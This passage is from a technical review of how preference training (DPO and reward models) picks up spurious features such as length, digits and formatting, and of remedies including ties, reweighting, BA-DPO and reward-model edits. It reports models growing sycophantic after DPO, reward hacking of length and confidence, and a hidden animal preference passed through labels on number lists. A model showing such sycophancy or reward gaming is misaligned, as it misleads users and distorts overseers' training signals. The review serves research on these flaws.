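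For safety, reward shaping was the only approach that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without increasing refusals of harmless ones. Inoculation prompting gave no consistent improvement. Activation steering worked poorly when applied to the chosen responses and better when applied to the rejected ones.

The narrow behaviours were hardest to prevent. Even with the best approach for each, only made-up links fell by a statistically significant amount, and Goodfire acknowledges that they did not return to their earlier level. Filtering out the matching fan-fiction pairs did not stop DPO from making fan fiction more likely. Bhalla and colleagues found many more of these stories in the instruction data used before DPO, and suspect that other preference pairs strengthened a tendency the model already had.

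### Testing the cause by retraining

The fan-fiction result shows that finding pairs that match a behaviour doesn't prove they caused it. The direct test is to change those pairs and train again. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) ran this test on an unwanted behaviour in OLMo 2. After DPO, the model sometimes complied with a harmful request if the user added a harmless formatting instruction, such as a word limit.

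They used the model's internal activity to find the preference pairs whose chosen and rejected responses differed in the same way as the model's answers before and after DPO. They then retrained the model, either without the best-matching pairs or with the labels on those pairs reversed. Both changes greatly reduced the behaviour, and reversing the labels reduced it more.

This is strong evidence that these pairs contributed to the behaviour. However, the method needs a trained model that already misbehaves, so it explains a problem only after the fact. The evidence is also not fully independent support for Goodfire's approach, because Aranguri works there and is an author of both studies.

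### When the pairs look harmless

An audit can miss a trait if no individual pair seems to express it. Blank and colleagues found that DPO made Olmo 3 more sycophantic even though the preference pairs contained almost no sycophantic responses. Bhalla and colleagues also found few clear examples of sycophancy in Dolci apart from the physics questions, but DPO changed Llama's overall sycophancy only slightly in their broader tests. The two studies used different models and tests, so it is unclear whether their findings conflict.

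In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) tested a more extreme case, in which the responses were only lists of numbers. They asked Qwen 2.5 7B to continue short number sequences and collected five continuations for each prompt. A second copy of the same model, told that it loved a certain animal, such as cats, judged the continuations.

The judge did not state a preference. Instead, Magistrali and colleagues calculated how likely it was to produce each list with the instruction about cats and with a neutral one:

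score = log p(list, with the cat instruction) − log p(list, with a neutral instruction)

The highest-scoring list became the chosen response, and the lowest-scoring list became the rejected response. They trained the first model on these pairs with DPO, and another copy on the same pairs with the labels reversed. Then they asked both models to pick a favourite animal from five options, using 50 versions of the question.

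If the labels carried no information about the animal, each model should give it the higher probability in about half of the questions. The model trained on the original labels gave the higher probability in 82% of questions for cats and 96% for lions, but only 52% for pandas. Both models had trained on the same lists, so the labels must have caused the differences for cats and lions.

The effect may depend on the unusual way of judging. When the judge chose between two lists by answering with a letter, as AI judges normally do, the figures were 0% for cats, 12% for lions and 34% for pandas. The original labels therefore tended to make the model favour the animal less than the reversed labels did. The results were mixed with a judge that the researchers had also trained to love the animal.

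Digit density could hardly reveal such a preference, since every response is almost entirely digits. A classifier that counted how often each number occurred might still distinguish the chosen lists from the rejected ones, because the judge's scores depend on the numbers. Even then, a developer looking at those numbers would have no reason to connect them with cats.

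## What stops a spurious feature from being learned?

A model learns to reward digits when too few of its training pairs show that digits don't matter. Developers can add pairs, reweight the existing ones, change the loss or edit a reward model after training. Deleting every pair in which digit density differs isn't practical, because that would remove most of the data. Using more generators, as described earlier, solved only part of the problem.

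### Adding ties

Moya and colleagues propose adding ties, which are pairs of equally good responses that differ in a spurious feature. For digit density, a tie could consist of two answers to the planet question:

- "Jupiter, some 11 times as wide as Earth."
- "Jupiter, some eleven times as wide as Earth."

When two answers state the same facts and differ only in whether numbers are written as numerals or spelled out, neither is better. A coin toss decides which one to mark as chosen, and the pair then goes into ordinary DPO training. Over many such ties, the version with numerals is marked as chosen about half the time. Always choosing the spelled-out version would instead teach the model to avoid numerals.

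The random labels penalize any preference between the two versions. If a tie has margin m, its average loss over the two possible labels is

−½ × (log σ(m) + log σ(−m))

For a tied pair, the loss averaged over the two possible preference labels is lowest, at 0.69, when the margin is 0. It rises to 0.81 for a margin of 1 and 1.13 for a margin of 2, whichever version the model favours. Training on ties therefore pushes the model to score both versions equally.

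In the two-feature model from earlier, the margin of a tie is β × w_s × Δ_s, because the two responses have the same quality. The quality weight w_q does not appear, so ties put no direct pressure on it. Suppose a share α of the training pairs are ordinary and the rest are ties, and let T be the average squared difference in digit density within a tie. With random labels, ties contribute nothing to μ_q, μ_s, Σ_qq or Σ_qs. After dividing by α, the equations for the final weights are

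Σ_qq w_q + Σ_qs w_s = (2/β) μ_q

Σ_qs w_q + (Σ_ss + T × (1 − α)/α) w_s = (2/β) μ_s

Only the lower equation has changed. Its extra term acts as a penalty on the weight for digit density alone. If digit density and quality are uncorrelated, the share of the spurious weight that remains is

α Σ_ss / (α Σ_ss + (1 − α) T)

With 75% ordinary pairs and a T five times as large as Σ_ss, the remaining share is 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 5) = 37.5%. Moya and colleagues prove that this is an upper bound, and a correlation with quality reduces the share further. In the earlier example where both weights were 0.133, the weight on digit density falls to 0.041, or 31% of its former value. The weight on quality rises to 0.179, because some of the credit that had gone to digit density now goes to quality.

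The effect of ties depends on how much the two responses in each tie differ in digit density, as well as on the number of ties. If they differed only as much as responses in ordinary pairs do, the same 25% of ties could leave 75% of the spurious weight in place.

Ties are especially useful when a spurious feature always accompanies quality, because ordinary pairs then don't counteract it. In the weighted-sum model, even a small share of ties would eventually reduce the spurious weight to zero.

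The Jupiter tie has a flaw because spelling out the number lengthens the answer from 40 characters to 44. If every tie changes digits and length together, a model can score both versions equally by giving a bonus for digits that cancels a bonus for length. To prevent this, developers would also need ties in which length varies independently of digits.

### How well ties work

In simulations with linear models, ties shrank the spurious weights by about as much as the formula predicts. Moya and colleagues then tested ties on the small neural network that had picked the better item in only about 25% of pairs when the spurious correlation was reversed. When a quarter of the training pairs were ties, the network picked the better item in about 70% of those reversed pairs, and its accuracy on ordinary pairs stayed the same. Ties made little difference with small training sets, where errors from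 the limited sample were still the larger problem.

In the hotel task, each tie paired two hotels of nearly equal value that differed as much as possible in the seven irrelevant attributes. Ties made up about 70% of the training pairs, and this share was not tuned.

| Spurious attributes in the test pairs | Without ties | With ties |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated with value, as in training | 92% | 92% |
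| Not correlated with value | 74% | 83% |
| Correlation reversed | 64% | 87% |

Ties removed most of the accuracy loss from reversing the correlation, without lowering accuracy on ordinary pairs. If the model still gave these attributes some positive weight, its accuracy should be lowest after the reversal, but it was four points higher than with no correlation. With 2,000 test pairs of each kind, chance is unlikely to explain this. The test sets may differ in difficulty, or the model may use the attributes in a way that a single weight can't describe.

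Ties can make a model worse at ranking ordinary pairs if it can't judge quality well, because digits can help it rank those pairs and ties remove that help.

Whether developers must know the spurious feature depends on how they make the ties. If they know it, they can change it directly, as in the Jupiter example. If they only suspect certain features, such as length and formatting, they can rewrite responses to vary each one while keeping the content the same. If they don't suspect any particular feature, Moya and colleagues suggest building ties from responses to other prompts. Two answers written for other questions are about equally useless for this one, but they differ in many surface features. *RRM*, described earlier, uses a similar idea to train reward models. Moya and colleagues' experiments used only known features, so they don't show how well ties work against unknown ones.

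Two responses that differ slightly in quality give similar results to two of equal quality, as long as they differ much more in the spurious feature.

### Choosing which ties to add

A model learns much more from some ties than from others. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) start by training a model on ordinary pairs alone and measuring its margin on each candidate tie. Since the two responses in a tie are equally good, any margin must come from spurious features.

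A tie's effect on the spurious weights is proportional to tanh(m/2), where m is the margin between the model's scores for the two responses. This factor is 0 when m is 0, 0.46 when m is 1 and 0.96 when m is 4, so the model learns nothing from a tie whose responses already get equal scores. The simplest selection rule therefore keeps the ties with the largest margins, regardless of which response the model favours. This requires only running the model on each tie.

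A rule that requires more computation estimates each tie's influence, which is how much adding the tie would reduce the model's overall reliance on spurious features. The estimate accounts for how the other weights readjust, so it can identify ties that would increase that reliance. In simulations with linear models, it correctly predicted in 99.8% of cases whether a tie would reduce or increase reliance.

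The researchers then tested both rules on Llama 3.2 1B. In the hotel task with reversed correlations, 500 ties chosen by margin gave 92.1% accuracy, compared with 74.6% for 500 chosen at random. Even 300 ties chosen by margin gave higher accuracy than 750 chosen at random.

The other task used pairs in which the safe response was always preferred and usually contained more copies of an emoji. To make a tie, the researchers paired a safe response with a copy of it without emojis. On test pairs where the safe response usually had fewer emojis, accuracy was 68.4% with 500 ties chosen by margin and 59.3% with 500 chosen at random. The influence rule, which takes more computation, did about as well as the margin rule on the hotel task and worse on the emoji task.

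The margin rule doesn't require knowing the spurious feature, but the researchers used that knowledge to create the ties. The rule also depends on the two responses in each tie being equally good. If a program made a mistake when spelling out "120,536", a good model would score the correct version much higher. The rule would select this pair, and its random label would train the model to ignore the mistake. How to build reliable ties and how many to add remain open questions.

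### Reweighting the existing pairs

Developers can also keep the dataset and change how much each pair counts. *Patterning in Practice* did this for a reward model built on Gemma 2 9B, in the experiment described earlier. To find the weights, Wang and colleagues sampled many slightly altered copies of the trained reward model and measured how the loss on each training pair varied with the loss on RM-Bench's Easy, Normal and Hard pairs across these copies. If the copies that did better on a training pair also tended to do better on Hard pairs, giving that pair more weight should improve Hard accuracy.

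They then calculated weights that should lower the loss on Hard pairs and raise it on Easy ones. About 5% of the pairs got a negative weight, and for these they swapped the chosen and rejected labels.

The 14-point gain on Hard pairs reported earlier came with an equal loss on Easy ones. Overall accuracy on RM-Bench fell by only 0.4 points, and accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 77.4% to 76.0%. The reward model became much less biased toward long and formatted responses, but no better at recognizing good ones.

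The new weights also reduced accuracy on RM-Bench's safety prompts that a model should answer, which test for excessive refusal. On the Easy pairs for these prompts, accuracy fell from 96% to 52%. Wang and colleagues traced most of the drop to 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected response was a short refusal and the chosen one was at least twice as long. Their method had reduced the average weight of these pairs to 0.27. When they reset those weights to 1, accuracy fell by only 13 points, and the gain on Hard pairs remained. The longer responses in these pairs were better for reasons other than length, but the length correction had partly removed that preference from the training signal.

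A finer version sets separate goals for five prompt categories. It raised Hard accuracy by 10.2 points and overall accuracy by 1.7, and almost eliminated the side effect. But accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by 4.3 points, so the finer goals may have fitted the weights more closely to RM-Bench.

This method requires test pairs in which the spurious feature conflicts with quality, but nobody has to name or measure the feature. RM-Bench provides such pairs for length and formatting. For digit density, a developer would first have to build them.

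Calculating the effects of all the training pairs took about 2,000 hours of computing on high-end chips. The same weights also raised Hard accuracy for two other Gemma 2 models, by 16.0 points for the 2B model and 13.6 for the 27B model, but by only 2.8 points for Llama 3.1 8B.

### Changing the loss

If raters share a taste for some attribute, DPO can represent it only by making the language model favour that attribute. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, add a separate number, θ, to represent the taste:

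loss = −log σ(DPO margin + θ × (a_chosen − a_rejected))

Here a is 1 if a response has the attribute and 0 if it does not. The formula resembles the reward shaping from the previous section, except that θ is trained along with the language model. If raters favour the attribute, θ grows, and pairs whose labels the attribute helps to explain have less influence on the language model. When both responses have the attribute, or neither does, the pair has the same effect as in ordinary DPO. The finished language model doesn't include θ.

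Even a slight preference for an attribute can have a large effect in DPO. In the optimal solution given earlier, a bonus of c points for an attribute multiplies by e^(c/β) the odds of a response that has it relative to an otherwise equal response that doesn't. When β is 0.1, a bonus of 0.1 multiplies the odds by 2.7, and a bonus of 0.5 multiplies them by 148.

A developer can't tell from the labels whether the raters are biased or the attribute really makes responses better. If θ goes up by some amount and the model's reward for the attribute goes down by the same amount, every predicted label stays the same, so the developer has to decide which explanation to accept. In Ferrara and colleagues' standard setup, θ starts at zero and training leaves the attribute about as common as it was in the reference model. A developer can also set a target rate for the attribute.

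Ferrara and colleagues tested the method against a known bias by adding signatures to responses from UltraFeedback. On average, sixty simulated raters favoured first names associated with women and with Black people. The table shows how likely each kind of name was to appear in the signature when training used one θ per attribute.

| Trained model | Names associated with | Before | DPO | BA-DPO |
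|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Women | 50% | 96% | 55% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Black people | 52% | 99% | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Women | 47% | 97% | 49% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Black people | 52% | 99% | 56% |

BA-DPO removed 81% to 95% of the shift that DPO caused. With the signatures removed, a reward model scored BA-DPO's responses about as highly as DPO's. The correction was weakest for the Qwen model on names associated with Black people. A third of the simulated raters had the opposite bias on this attribute, so their votes partly cancelled the others' and θ settled below the average bias.

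Ferrara and colleagues also used real judgments from 227 annotators, with length as the attribute. They counted a response as long if it had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other. The Qwen model's answers averaged 289 tokens before training, 385 after DPO and 341 after BA-DPO. For Llama, the averages were 310, 378 and 344.

Some of the extra length may be justified, so these averages don't show whether BA-DPO removed the right amount. Ferrara and colleagues also compared how well the implicit reward predicted labels on pairs with and without a large length difference. After DPO, the reward did better on pairs with a large difference, by 12.6 points for Qwen and 9.5 for Llama. BA-DPO reduced these gaps to 1.9 and 3.4 points. An existing method with a fixed length penalty shortened answers more, but it reversed the gap, which suggests it overcorrected.

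It is unclear whether preventing a model from learning length as a spurious feature lowers the quality of its answers. The judge gave Qwen's answers the same average score after BA-DPO as after DPO, but it gave Llama's answers 6.1 after BA-DPO and 6.5 after DPO. At that model size, the judge ranked the methods by the length of their answers, so Llama's lower score may reflect the judge's own length bias.

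BA-DPO works only if the developer declares the attribute and a program can measure it. Digit density would qualify, since the attribute can be a number as well as a yes-or-no property.

### Editing a reward model

A developer who uses a separate reward model can correct it without retraining. Fein and colleagues' correction, described earlier, removes a direction from the hidden representation h. *BiasReducer* instead edits w, the list of weights that turns h into a score. For an attribute such as length, Liu and colleagues estimate the direction C in which h changes as the attribute increases. The new weights are

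w′ = w − λ × (w · C) / (C · C) × C

With λ at 1, movement along C no longer affects the score. But C may also contain information about quality. Suppose h has one number for quality and one for length, and w is (2, 1). If longer responses are usually better, C might be (0.6, 0.8). The full correction changes the weights to (0.8, −0.6), which cuts the weight on quality by more than half and penalizes length. With λ at 0.5, the weights are (1.4, 0.2), so the score keeps more of the weight on quality and almost ignores length.

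Liu and colleagues therefore choose λ separately for each attribute, picking the correction that changes scores the most without lowering accuracy on held-out pairs by more than a fixed amount. For a new dataset, the program ranks the attributes by how strongly they affect the scores and can apply several corrections together. This step requires no data on which responses people preferred.

The attributes come from a fixed list that includes length, formatting, confidence, hedging, sycophancy and emojis, so the developer must list possible biases in advance but doesn't have to know which ones matter for a particular dataset.

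The table shows average accuracy over five reward models. For comparison, Liu and colleagues also retrained the same reward models using the approach from *RRM*.

| Benchmark | Original | Retrained | BiasReducer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, Hard pairs | 52.5% | 56.8% | 60.8% |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8% | 37.6% | 50.8% |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0% | 71.6% | 73.9% |

All three benchmarks focus on cases where surface features mislead, so they don't measure what happens when style and quality agree. Results from language models trained with the reward models are more informative. Training Qwen3 4B with an original reward model lengthened its answers from an average of 274 words to 331. With the edited version, its answers averaged 285 words, and an AI judge rated their quality at 4.5 out of 10, compared with 4.3 with the original. For Llama 3.2 3B, the edited version led to shorter answers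 of about the same quality. Both language models were also less sycophantic with the edited version.

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* describes a gentler edit called CIRM. The researchers find the neurons whose activity best tracks five features: length, number of paragraphs, word overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold type. They then fix each neuron at its median value, so that it no longer varies between responses. They edited less than 2% of neurons in the two reward models they tested.

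CIRM changed accuracy only slightly. For one reward model, accuracy on Hard pairs rose from 45.7% to 47.6%, while accuracy on Easy pairs fell from 86.7% to 86.2%. For the other, Hard accuracy fell from 49.8% to 49.0%. As with *BiasReducer*, developers have to choose the features in advance.

### Does removing one bias strengthen another?

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) argues that correcting one spurious feature can redirect training to another. Spurious features tend to correlate with one another, and a reward model usually rewards several of them. For example, a language model that can no longer raise its score by writing longer responses can still raise it by sounding more confident.

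A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose a reward model adds 0.4 points for each standard deviation of length and 0.3 for each standard deviation of confidence. In the language model's responses, the two features follow bell curves and have a correlation of −0.5, because shorter responses leave out more hedges. With β at 1, training changes the average of each feature by its own reward plus the correlation times the other feature's reward:

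| Reward used in training | Change in length | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Length and confidence | 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.3 = +0.25 | 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.4 = +0.10 |
| Confidence only | 0 − 0.5 × 0.3 = −0.15 | 0.3 − 0.5 × 0 = +0.30 |

The reward for confidence is the same in both rows, but confidence rises three times as much when length is no longer rewarded, because the reward for longer answers had been limiting the increase. If length and confidence were positively correlated, removing the reward for length would make confidence rise less.

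Testing the corrected reward model on a fixed set of responses would not reveal this problem. The test would show that length no longer affects the score and that the reward for confidence is unchanged. The problem depends on how the features correlate in the responses of the language model being trained.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that the same correction can have different outcomes depending on the language model at the start of training. Even with the same reward model and test data, the correction can succeed cleanly, succeed with a side effect, shift the bias to another feature or overcorrect. No score calculated from the test data can distinguish these outcomes, even if the true quality of every test response is known.

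They also trained Llama 3.2 3B by reinforcement learning with one of the Skywork V2 reward models, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Correct answers to open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Stated confidence also became a worse guide to whether an answer was correct, though accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty must have caused the changes.

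This is good evidence that a length penalty can do harm, but it doesn't show that the rise in confidence caused the loss of accuracy. The rise was small, and pressure to be brief could have lowered accuracy directly. Part of the harm may also have come from a penalty much larger than the bias it was meant to remove, since in Fein and colleagues' tests this reward model only slightly favoured longer answers to the same open-ended prompt.

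A model rewarded for one feature doesn't necessarily learn another that correlates with it. In 14,375 responses from eight language models to people who had behaved badly, those that took the person's side were on average 125 characters shorter. A length penalty could therefore favor sycophancy, but Lamparth and colleagues found no clear increase in sycophancy in their training experiment.

Other studies also give mixed evidence on whether suppressing one spurious feature strengthens others. Ferrara and colleagues found that adding a strong length penalty to DPO raised the share of answers with formatting from 62% under ordinary DPO to 70%. The same penalty shortened answers to an average of only 138 tokens, and a weaker penalty had no clear effect on formatting. In the CIRM study, two existing length corrections raised the average number of exclamation marks per answer from 0.50 to between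 0.62 and 0.66 with one reward model, but not with the other. In Bhalla and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, suppressing one kind of formatting usually reduced other kinds too, as the simplified example predicts for positively correlated features.

Researchers seldom check for substitution in published tests of corrections. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 studies and found that none reported enough information to rule it out. Twelve of the studies showed an improvement in the trained language model but did not track other features that might have changed.

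They also retested a published length correction on five reward models. Over all responses, it reduced the average strength of the correlation between length and score from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same AlpacaEval prompt, the four newer models tended to give higher scores to shorter answers after the correction, and in three of them this bias was stronger than the original length bias had been in either direction.

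### Which remedies avoid substitution?

None of the remedies guarantees that training won't replace one spurious feature with another. In the earlier calculation, ties moved weight from digit density to quality. But if longer responses also tend to contain more digits, ties that vary only digits can move some of that weight to length. The hotel experiment doesn't test for this, because its ties varied all seven irrelevant attributes together. The model also chose between given hotels instead of writing responses, so it could not start writing in a different style.

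BA-DPO has a similar weakness. When Ferrara and colleagues declared only one of the two attributes in the signatures, the model still learned the other, and the method removed less of the declared one.

Developers can reduce the risk by correcting several features together, using ties that vary many features, several attributes in BA-DPO, or several *BiasReducer* edits. Lamparth and colleagues caution that training can still push the model toward features missing from the list of corrections. Ties made from responses to different prompts might cover some of these features, since they don't depend on a list.

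Lamparth and colleagues recommend checking for substitution by using the corrected reward to train at least two different language models or to select their responses. Developers should then compare correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy with and without the correction. The *BiasReducer* experiments come fairly close. They use two language models and measure quality, length and sycophancy, but those measures would not reveal a rise in confidence. A developer who adds ties for digit density would likewise need to check more than the number of digits in the model's answers.
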